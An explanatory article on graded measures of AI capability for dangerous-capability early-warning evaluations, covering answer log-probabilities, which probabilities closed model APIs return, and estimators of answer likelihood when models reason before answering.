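# Measuring AI capability on a continuous scale without token probabilities

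## What a continuous capability signal is

A continuous capability signal is a graded measurement of what an AI model can do that can change even while the model still fails the full task. Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities look for such signals because many of their tests return only a pass or a fail. The oldest such signal for language models is the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Evaluators have turned to substitutes because companies that sell access to models often withhold this probability, and because it has no clear definition for much of what current models do.

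Suppose an evaluator asks two models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, and each fails ten times out of ten. The first model never finds the vulnerable service. The second finds it, recovers a password, logs in and then misses the last step. Both score zero out of ten, although the second came much closer to success, so telling them apart requires a different measurement. Such cases are common. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tests models on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises with a hidden string to recover, and reports that models frequently find credentials or gain a first foothold without completing the challenge. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes the same problem for models that operate websites, where a binary score does not separate a run that achieves nothing useful from one that meets most of the requirements.

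### What evaluators want the signal for

The demand for a continuous capability signal comes largely from company safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures, for example by helping with cyberattacks. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how near a model is to such a level. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the safety buffer looks too thin, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

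A buffer of this kind needs a measurement that changes before the model can do the whole task, so a test that reads zero until then can't provide one. Rare successes also matter, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one run to work. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that for high-risk tasks even a low probability of success may be unacceptable.

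### The probability of a known answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

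An evaluator who already knows the right answer can use the same machinery without waiting for the model to produce it. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The evaluator reads off the probability of "Charles" after the question, then the probability of "Darwin" after the question plus "Charles", and multiplies the two. For an answer of L tokens:

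P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Here each p is the probability of one token given the question and all the earlier tokens of the answer. The log-probability is the logarithm of this number, and it turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

The logarithm also spreads out probabilities near zero, which are the ones a failing model gives to right answers. If one model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and its successor gives it one in a thousand, the natural logarithm rises from −13.8 to −6.9, half of the way to certainty at 0. Ten sampled answers would rarely reveal the change, since even the better model has only about a 1% chance of getting at least one right. If the evaluator always takes the most probable token, the score can stay at exactly zero until the right token becomes the most probable.

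*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly do well. On an arithmetic benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. For six such tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, Wei and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the target text. The loss improved among small models whose scores on the ordinary metrics were flat and close to random. Wei and colleagues noted that the loss did not explain why the jump occurred or let them predict the scale at which it would.

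### Why tasks with many steps hide progress

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and the steps are independent. The success rate, meaning the probability that one complete, unaided run solves the task, is then the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Success rate on the whole task | Natural log of the success rate | Average runs per success | Chance that ten runs all fail |
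|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 1,024 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | −5.1 | 165 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | −3.6 | 35 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 11% | −2.2 | 9 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 35% | −1.1 | 3 | 1% |

The model improves a great deal at each step between 0.5 and 0.8, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11%. An evaluator with ten runs would probably see no successes at 0.7, and would see none about a third of the time at 0.8. At 0.9 the task looks more or less solvable. Højmark and colleagues describe this effect in multi-step work, where a slight fall in the error rate can greatly raise the success rate because one mistake can derail the whole attempt.

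The same arithmetic applies to the tokens of a single answer. If a model must get L tokens exactly right, and gets each one right with probability p, its accuracy is roughly p to the power L, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply even if p improves smoothly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many reported jumps came from the choice of metric, and they tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they replaced exact match with token edit distance, which counts how many tokens separate the output from the target, scores for the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they kept exact match but generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, which the original tests had too few questions to detect.

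Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that tokens are not really independent. Steps in a real task are not independent either, because a model that misunderstands the task at the start will tend to fail at every later step, while one that understands it may do well throughout. The table therefore shows how progress can go unnoticed, but it can't be used to calculate the true success rate of a real task.

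A graded metric does not always produce a smooth curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and scored them on accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score. All three improved abruptly once the training loss had fallen below a certain point. Some of the roughness comes from the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the raw log-probability of the correct choice had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options summed to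 one lowered that share to 40%, because the score then also depended on how much probability each wrong option received. Converting to accuracy weakened the relation further.

The argument over emergence remains open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo decided which results counted as emergent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. For early warning, evaluators do not need to settle the argument. They can use the narrower finding that a log-probability can show improvement among models that all score near zero. There is weaker evidence that log-probabilities rise steadily enough to predict when scores will start to rise.

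### Where answer probability stops working

Answer probability is sometimes unavailable or hard to compute. The company running the model may return no token probabilities, or only a few. The model may also write a long chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning, before it answers. The probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning that came before it, so a proper figure would have to sum over every chain of thought that could lead to that answer.

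The remaining case is when the output is a series of actions. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that prompts the model repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. An agent's trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning, the actions and what the environment returned. No single trajectory is the correct one. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across about four files on average. Two programmers would be unlikely to write the same solution of that length. An evaluator could compute the probability of a reference solution written by a human expert, but it would be tiny even for a model that reliably wrote a different fix that worked. *Calibration as a First-Class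 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) states that sequence probabilities are available when there is a single canonical target, but that when many answers are valid there is no one sequence to measure.

Without token probabilities, a continuous signal can come from other measurements. Some are based on counts, such as how often repeated runs succeed, how success grows with the budget, or how many software tests a program passes. Others measure how far an agent got in its environment or how much help it needed. A third group relies on a judgement of quality, made by a grader or by the model itself.

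All of these describe a model together with its set-up. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do, and weak elicitation gives a low reading that is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. If the scaffold improved between two tests, a rise in the signal may come entirely from the scaffold. Google accepts that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it does in its risk assessments, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. The exception is AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. Its policy states that evaluators "seek to apply" suitable scaffolding and computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores such policies, had objected to near-identical wording because "seek" expresses an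 intent rather than a commitment, and because the company did not justify why its effort would match that of a determined attacker.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many substitutes for token probabilities produce an estimated probability, such as "this agent would solve the task 2% of the time". Evaluators can check these estimates for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the runs given a 30% chance should succeed. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank successes above failures, regardless of their exact values.

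The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If six of ten predictions at 0.9 confidence succeed and four of ten at 0.4 succeed, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, a choice that researchers rarely justify in their papers.

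The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as the probability of winning a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A signal can do well on either measure and badly on the other. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ECE can be zero while AUROC is 0.5, as happens when a forecaster gives the average success rate for every task. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes the opposite case, a method that ranks every answer perfectly but never reports a confidence above 0.001.

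The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into three parts, calibration, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Here, calibration error is the average squared gap between the predicted and observed success rates. Resolution is how well the predictions separate cases into groups with different success rates, and uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate.

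Kaddour and colleagues asked agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex to review finished code written by the same model and estimate the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73%, but the true rate was 35%. A forecaster who said 73% every time would have a Brier score of 0.37, of which 0.14 comes from miscalibration and 0.23 from the uncertainty in the tasks. Saying 35% every time would remove the 0.14, but the forecaster still could not tell a good patch from a bad one.

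The actual estimates varied from task to task but were not very useful for telling successes from failures. Their AUROC was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance. Their ECE was 0.42, which Kaddour and colleagues reduced to 0.01 by fitting a curve that converts stated estimates into observed frequencies. A rising curve of this sort preserves the order of the predictions, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Fitting the curve also requires both successes and failures, and a task that a model has failed ten times out of ten provides no successes.

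## Which probabilities closed APIs reveal

Most outside evaluators use a company's models through an API, which lets their programs send text to the company's servers and get text back. The company decides how many of the model's token probabilities to return with the text. For their current models, OpenAI and Anthropic return too few for an evaluator to score a known answer directly.

### Five kinds of access

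Take the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* again, and suppose that a weak model answers "Alfred Wallace".

Supplied-text scoring gives the evaluator the most information. The evaluator sends the question together with the answer "Charles Darwin", and the API returns the log-probability of each token in that answer, even if the model would have written something else. Computing the answer probability or the likelihood of a reference solution requires these values. The method works even when the model assigns the right answer a very low probability.

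Some APIs return log-probabilities only for text that the model generated. The evaluator then learns how probable "Alfred" and "Wallace" were, which shows the model's confidence in its wrong answer but not the probability of the right one. Developers mostly use these numbers as a rough confidence score, for instance to decide which automatic classifications a person should check.

An API may also list the few most probable alternatives at each position. If the model writes "Alfred", the first list might still show "Charles" with a probability of 0.05. But the second list gives the tokens likely to follow "Alfred", so it doesn't show how likely "Darwin" would be after "Charles". Top alternatives therefore suit multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter and all the letters often appear in the list.

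Prefilling means writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to its Claude models, gives the example of a question asking for the Greek name for the Sun, with the answer prefilled as "The best answer is (" so that the next token should be a letter. If an API offers both prefilling and top alternatives, an evaluator can prefill "Charles", look for "Darwin" in the list for the next token, and score a known answer one token at a time. This takes one request per token and fails as soon as a token is missing from its list. Without log-probabilities, an evaluator can still prefill the answer, sample the next letter many times, and count how often each letter appears. With 100 samples, the estimate for a letter whose true probability is 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

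The last kind of access is to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it. An evaluator needs this text to use supplied-text scoring to find the probability of an answer after a particular chain of thought. Estimators of the marginal answer likelihood use this probability.

### What OpenAI returns

An older part of OpenAI's API, described in *Completions*, could score text supplied by the evaluator. It could return the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position, and its "echo" option added the supplied text to the result. OpenAI later withdrew log-probabilities for echoed text from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but kept them on babbage-002 and davinci-002, two base models not trained to follow instructions. *Completions* lists only these three models for this part of the API, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for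 all three.

The newer parts of the API return log-probabilities for generated text, but there are further limits for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer quotes an error that can appear when requesting log-probabilities from these models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to a post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction dates back to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

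Developers then noticed that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned log-probabilities when reasoning was switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* confirms that these models support log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort setting is "none". Requesting them with any other setting raises an error, as does requesting them from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano with any setting.

Even with reasoning off, developers found gaps that the guide does not mention. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer ran the same requests on four models, and all four returned the log-probability of each generated token. Requests for two or more alternatives per token failed with a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.1 returned up to five. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives but that GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

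In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a plain reply but an empty list when the developer forced the reply into a fixed format. GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities in both cases. This fault matters more for evaluation because evaluators often force a format so that a program can read the answer, and on these models they could lose the log-probabilities by doing so. Each finding comes from one developer's tests, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since.

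OpenAI is also retiring older models that return log-probabilities. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, so evaluators who track log-probabilities on these models will have to start again with a successor.

For the current generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for Astra's release also says the model does not support log-probabilities.

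### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's reference page lists every request parameter, and none returns token probabilities. The page includes prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer, with a warning that some models reject it. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes software for building agents, Claude 4.6 and later versions don't support prefilling. An error message that a user posted in June 2026, in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, supports this for Opus 4.6. Evaluators of recent Claude models therefore can't get log-probabilities or, it seems, use prefilling.

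There is less evidence about Google's models. Google's Python library has an option for requesting log-probabilities, but a developer who used it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, got the error "Logprobs is not supported for the current model." The developer writes in *Get logprobs at output token level* that seemingly every model gave the same error. It is unconfirmed whether current Gemini models or xAI's Grok models return log-probabilities, so evaluators should send a test request before planning a measurement that needs them.

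| Models | Log-probabilities of generated text | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning can't be switched off | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude models | No | Anthropic, 10 November 2026 |
| Google Gemini models | Unconfirmed on current models; refused on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Developer's forum post |
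| xAI Grok models | Unconfirmed | None |

### What the returned values can miss

When an API returns log-probabilities with reasoning off, they describe a weaker set-up than the one that worries evaluators, because a person who wanted to misuse GPT-6 Sol would leave reasoning on. The log-probability of a right answer without reasoning could stay flat from one model to the next while performance with reasoning improved a great deal.

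The lists of alternatives are also too short for the cases that matter most, where a failing model gives the right token a very low probability. OpenAI's API returns at most 20 alternatives per token. If the twentieth has a probability of 0.0004 and the right token isn't listed, the evaluator knows only that the right token's probability is no higher than 0.0004. The evaluator therefore can't detect an improvement from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, though a failing model's right answers often have probabilities in this range.

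A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI produces the returned log-probabilities in a separate calculation, which hides information about special tokens and masks the probability of any generated token outside the top 20. If this unconfirmed claim is right, the returned values are least reliable for improbable tokens, which lower the log-probability of a whole text the most.

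Rounding log-probabilities has little effect on a short answer, but the errors can add up over a long one. If an API rounded each log-probability to two decimal places, each value could be off by up to 0.005. Over 200 tokens, the total log-probability could be off by as much as 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in the probability.

Repeated requests can also return slightly different probabilities. Servers process many users' requests together, and how they group them can affect the rounding in the calculation. An evaluator can measure this variation by sending the same request several times, and should not treat a change smaller than the spread as meaningful.

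The service can also change while the model's name stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and recommended that affected users rerun their evaluations. Without that notice, an evaluator who tested the models with images before and after the fix could have mistaken it for a gain in ability.

### Why companies restrict access

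Research in 2024 showed that the probabilities an API returns can reveal details of the model behind it. That gives companies a commercial reason to withhold the probabilities, although OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 state the restrictions without explaining them. A simpler reason may also apply to reasoning models, where the log-probability of a visible answer depends on a chain of thought that the customer can't see. If that reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the model may still give the answer a probability close to 1, which would mislead a customer who took it for the chance of being right.

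Anthropic does give a reason for encrypting Claude's chain of thought. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that the company wants to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can gain abilities, including ones useful for cyberattacks and weapons development, without the original's safeguards. OpenAI's API also returns encrypted reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*.

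An evaluator can still continue a conversation when the reasoning is encrypted, by sending the encrypted reasoning back with the next request. Anthropic has also begun to limit this. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the API returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a piece of reasoning have changed. The same check applies to four other recent models for accounts created since 31 August 2026. A developer can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model may then use many more tokens.

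These rules also affect evaluations of agents. Some tests resume a saved run from the middle with different tools or instructions, to see whether the change would have led to success. If the API drops the earlier reasoning, the evaluator can't tell whether a different result came from the change or from the missing reasoning. The rules also make runs harder to share. On four of the models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it. An outside evaluator with an unlinked account can continue a company's saved run, but the model will no longer have its earlier reasoning.

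These limits apply only to customers. The companies can compute the withheld probabilities on their own models, so they could use supplied-text scoring in their early-warning tests and publish the scores without releasing the token probabilities.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. This restores all five kinds of access. An evaluator can score any supplied text, read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, begin the answer with any words and read the full chain of thought. They can also keep using the same weights and software for years, whereas a model offered only through an API becomes unavailable once its owner retires it.

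This method gives the evaluator information only about the open-weight model. A closed model differs in size, training data and post-training, and it may be more capable. An open-weight model might assign a tiny probability to a correct answer that the closed model gives every time. The closed model may also have safeguards that the open-weight model lacks. For example, OpenAI runs classifiers on the output of GPT-5.6 that can block requests about cybersecurity or biology, including legitimate ones. A dangerous-capability test through that API could fail because of a classifier, while the same test on an open-weight model would measure the model alone.

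Trends in open-weight models may not transfer to closed models either. Even if the log-probability of right answers rises smoothly across one open-weight family before the models start answering correctly, a closed family could improve differently. Among the models that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied, the log-probability followed training compute more closely on some questions than on others.

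An evaluator can test a substitute for log-probabilities, such as a sampled success rate, by computing both on the same open-weight model and checking whether they rise together. If they do across several model families of different sizes, there is some reason to trust the substitute on a closed model, where the evaluator can't make the comparison.

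## Answer likelihood when a model reasons before answering

When a model reasons before answering, its chain of thought changes from run to run, and so does the probability of the answer. An evaluator who can read every token probability of an open-weight model therefore still has to decide which ones to use.

The marginal answer likelihood deals with this by summing over every chain of thought the model could have written:

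P(y|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) × P(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, z is a chain of thought and y is the answer. P(z|x) is the probability that the model writes that chain, and P(y|x, z), the conditional answer probability, is the probability that it then answers y. The marginal likelihood of y is the sum of P(z|x)P(y|x, z) over all possible chains. If only one answer string counts as correct, its marginal likelihood equals the success rate. Evaluators have to estimate the sum from a sample of chains, because a chain of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms.

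### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse with it

The probability a model assigns to an answer when it replies immediately is different from the probability when it reasons first. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet et al., 2025) therefore uses separate symbols for the two. A model might assign the correct product of two four-digit numbers a probability of 0.001 when it has to answer immediately and 0.9 after working it out step by step.

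The difference between the answer's likelihood with and without a chain of reasoning measures how much the chain helped. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes RLPR, a training method that rewards chains in roughly this way. RLPR averages the probabilities of the tokens in the right answer, subtracts the same average computed without the chain, and clips the result. This average differs from the answer's likelihood, which is the product of the token probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the likelihood is 0.09.

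The other number is the joint probability of one chain and its answer, P(z|x) × P(y|x, z), which is a single term of the sum. Suppose one chain leads to answer A with a joint probability of 0.10, and ten different chains lead to answer B with a joint probability of 0.05 each. The most probable single output ends in A, although the model gives answer B five times as often. The joint probability of a real chain is also extremely small. If the model gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole text would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, and a longer chain would score even lower, however good its answer was.

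### Counting correct answers and averaging their probabilities

The simplest way to estimate the marginal probability of a correct answer is to run the model n times and take the fraction of runs that are correct. The expected squared error of this estimate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*). Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs.

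An evaluator who can score supplied text can get more information from each run by sampling a chain of reasoning, stopping the model before it answers, inserting the correct answer and reading off its probability given the chain. The average over chains estimates the same marginal probability. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) uses this probability to train models, in a method called VeriFree. The paper proves that the variance of the training signal is never higher than with sampled answers, because averaging removes the randomness in which answer the model draws after each chain. The same argument applies to estimating the likelihood itself, provided there is a single correct answer string and answers are graded by exact match.

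How much this helps depends on whether the chain has already settled the answer. Take eight chains after which the right answer has these conditional probabilities:

0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01

The average is 0.378. If the model instead writes an answer after each chain, it will most likely be right three times out of eight, which gives 0.375. The variance of a single counted run shows why the two are so close:

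p(1 − p) = variance of P(y|x, z) between chains + average of P(y|x, z) × (1 − P(y|x, z))

For these eight values the formula gives 0.235 = 0.218 + 0.017. Averaging removes only the 0.017, about 7% of the total, so eight averaged chains give a less precise estimate than nine counted ones. Almost all the uncertainty comes from which chain the model writes, and reading token probabilities at the end doesn't reduce it.

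Some evidence suggests that reasoning chains usually settle the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, asking them to reason and answer again over several rounds with the earlier rounds still in view. The first answer had an ordinary log-probability, but after one more round it rose almost to zero, meaning the model was nearly certain. On OK-VQA, a set of image questions, models tended to be more confident in an answer that their chain mentioned more often, even when the answer was wrong. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, it assigns very little probability to the right one.

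Averaging helps a great deal when the chains don't determine the answer. If the conditional probability of the correct answer were 0.01 after each of the eight chains, averaging would give exactly 0.01, while eight sampled answers would all be wrong 92% of the time.

An evaluator who can't score supplied text but can restart the model from a finished chain can still sample several answers after each chain. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) does this to train models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It holds each "thought" fixed and averages the reward over several answers, which separates the quality of the thought from chance in sampling the answer. In the eight-chain example, this would at best match the small gain from averaging.

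Inserting the right answer after a sampled chain can also produce a token sequence that the model would never have written, because a model may split the same characters into different tokens depending on what follows them. VeriFree avoids this by ending the chain just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer. Training became unstable when its developers cut the chain after the full tag instead.

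Zhou, Tan and colleagues also analyse adding up the joint token probabilities of all the distinct sampled chains that end in the same answer. The error of this estimate can shrink exponentially as the sample grows. On four sets of mathematics problems, a method built on it matched the accuracy of majority voting with at most half as many samples. The approach does not suit early warning, however, because the exponential gain fades when the answer's probability is low or when very many chains lead to it. The full method also sets the likelihood of improbable answers to zero, which would include most of a failing model's right answers.

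### When the right chains are rare

Dangerous-capability tests often concern models that seldom succeed. At a true success rate of 1%, a hundred runs contain no success 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. (The next section deals with confidence intervals for such counts.)

Averaging the answer's probability over sampled chains does little better. Suppose a problem has one key idea, which the model finds in one chain out of a hundred. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 after such a chain and 0.001 after any other. Its marginal probability is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%. If none of the sampled chains contains the idea, the average is 0.001, a tenth of the true value. This estimate is a graded number, but it only measures how likely the model is to answer correctly after failing to find the idea.

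Importance sampling goes looking for the rare chains. The evaluator draws chains from a second model, q, which has seen the right answer, and then corrects for the help:

P(y|x) = average over chains from q of [P(z|x) / q(z|x, y)] × P(y|x, z)

The ratio in brackets is the weight, which is small for a chain that the hinted model is far more likely to write than the original. If half the hinted chains contain the key idea, each of these contributes (0.01 / 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.018 and each of the others contributes (0.99 / 0.5) × 0.001 = 0.002, so the average is again 1%. Eight hinted chains give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 1,000 ordinary chains with averaging, or 1,200 with counting, to match that. The hinted model must also be able to write every chain that could lead to the answer, or the estimate will tend to be too low.

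In practice, the weights vary too much to give a reliable estimate when chains are long. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), much the same team as VeriFree's, train models on chains from a hinted model in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, and note that the ratio has high variance when a chain runs to thousands of tokens. The ratio for a chain is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithms of the per-token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight for a 2,000-token chain typically varies by a factor of about 90 in either direction. One or two chains with large weights would then determine the estimate.

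Their remedy is to raise the ratio to the power of one over the chain's length, which they acknowledge introduces some bias. That may be acceptable in training, where the weights only rank chains against each other, but it would invalidate a measurement. For a 2,000-token chain, a weight of e⁻²⁰ becomes 0.99, which almost removes the correction for the hint. In the key-idea example, the estimate would be near 45%, the success rate with the answer in view, when the true figure is 1%.

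*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* warns that hinted models may copy the answer into the chain. The right answer is then almost certain, even though the original model would hardly ever have written that chain. An exact weight would correct for this, but without it the evaluator is measuring whether the model can copy.

### Logs and lower bounds

Researchers often work with the logarithm of the likelihood, and the result then depends on whether they average over chains before or after taking the log. If two chains have conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the average is 0.45 and its log is −0.80. The average of the two logs is −3.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03. The average of logs can never exceed the log of the average, and a single chain with a very low probability makes it much lower. For the eight chains above, the average of logs corresponds to a probability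 of 0.07, while the true average is 0.378.

The average of logs can even move in the wrong direction. Compare two models:

| | Share of chains that reach the answer | Right answer's probability after those chains | Right answer's probability after other chains | Marginal likelihood | Average of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 0.9 | 0.001 | 9% | −6.2 |
| Newer model | 20% | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 20% | −9.2 |

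The newer model succeeds about twice as often, but its average log-likelihood is much lower because it assigns higher probability to its wrong answers.

Variational lower bounds are a family of estimates that sit at or below the true log-likelihood. For a hinted model q, the basic one is:

log P(y|x) ≥ average over chains from q of log P(y|x, z) − KL(q ‖ P(z|x))

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the hinted model's chains differ from those the original model would generate. It is subtracted as a penalty for using the hint. The bound is exact only when q generates each chain as often as the original model does among its runs that reach the right answer.

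In the key-idea example, where the true likelihood is 1%, the bound corresponds to 0.1% if q is the original model without a hint, 0.6% if half of q's chains contain the idea, and 0.9% if all of them do. An evaluator who doesn't know how good q is can't tell a weak model from a loose bound, and a rise from one model generation to the next could come from a stronger model or a tighter bound. But the true likelihood is at least as high as the bound, apart from sampling error.

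*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* tightens the bound by taking the log of the average weighted probability over K chains. On average, this gets closer to the true log-likelihood as K grows, but it brings back the unstable weights.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Counting correct answers | Final answers and a way to check them |
| Several answers per chain | Ability to restart the model from a finished chain |
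| Averaging conditional probabilities | The raw chain, and supplied-text scoring of the answer |
| Adding up sampled chains | Log-probabilities of all generated text, including the chain |
| Importance sampling | The raw chain, supplied-text scoring of both chain and answer, and the hinted model's own probabilities |
| Variational lower bounds | The same as importance sampling |

Most outside evaluators of the leading closed models can only count how often an answer appears across samples. If the reasoning chain usually determines the answer, counting gives most of the benefit of averaging the answer's probability over chains.

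### Experiments that used the marginal

VeriFree comes closest to testing the marginal as a capability signal. While training a base model, Qwen3-8B, it tracked the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and the average conditional probability of the right answer. The two had a correlation of 0.82. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run, and the training pushed up that same probability. The model's accuracy also rose from about 60% to 67%, so the result doesn't show whether the probability would rise in a model that still scores zero.

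*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses the marginal to pick better answers. It assumes that models often give the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one, even if they don't give it every time. Sharpening increases that lead by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. Earlier "power sampling" methods sharpen the joint probability of a chain and its answer, whereas this method sharpens the marginal. It uses the fact that the marginal to the power K equals the expected product of the answer's conditional probabilities over K independent chains. The program samples a set of chains and then writes one answer token by token, favouring tokens that are probable after all K chains in a group.

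They tested Qwen3 models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), short Python functions (HumanEval+) and contest programming (LiveCodeBench). These are the results for the 4B model with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.709 | 0.843 | 0.266 |
| Power sampling (joint) | 0.694 | 0.890 | 0.303 |
| Majority vote over 32 samples | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.274 |
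| Marginal sharpening, 32 chains | 0.842 | 0.915 | 0.309 |

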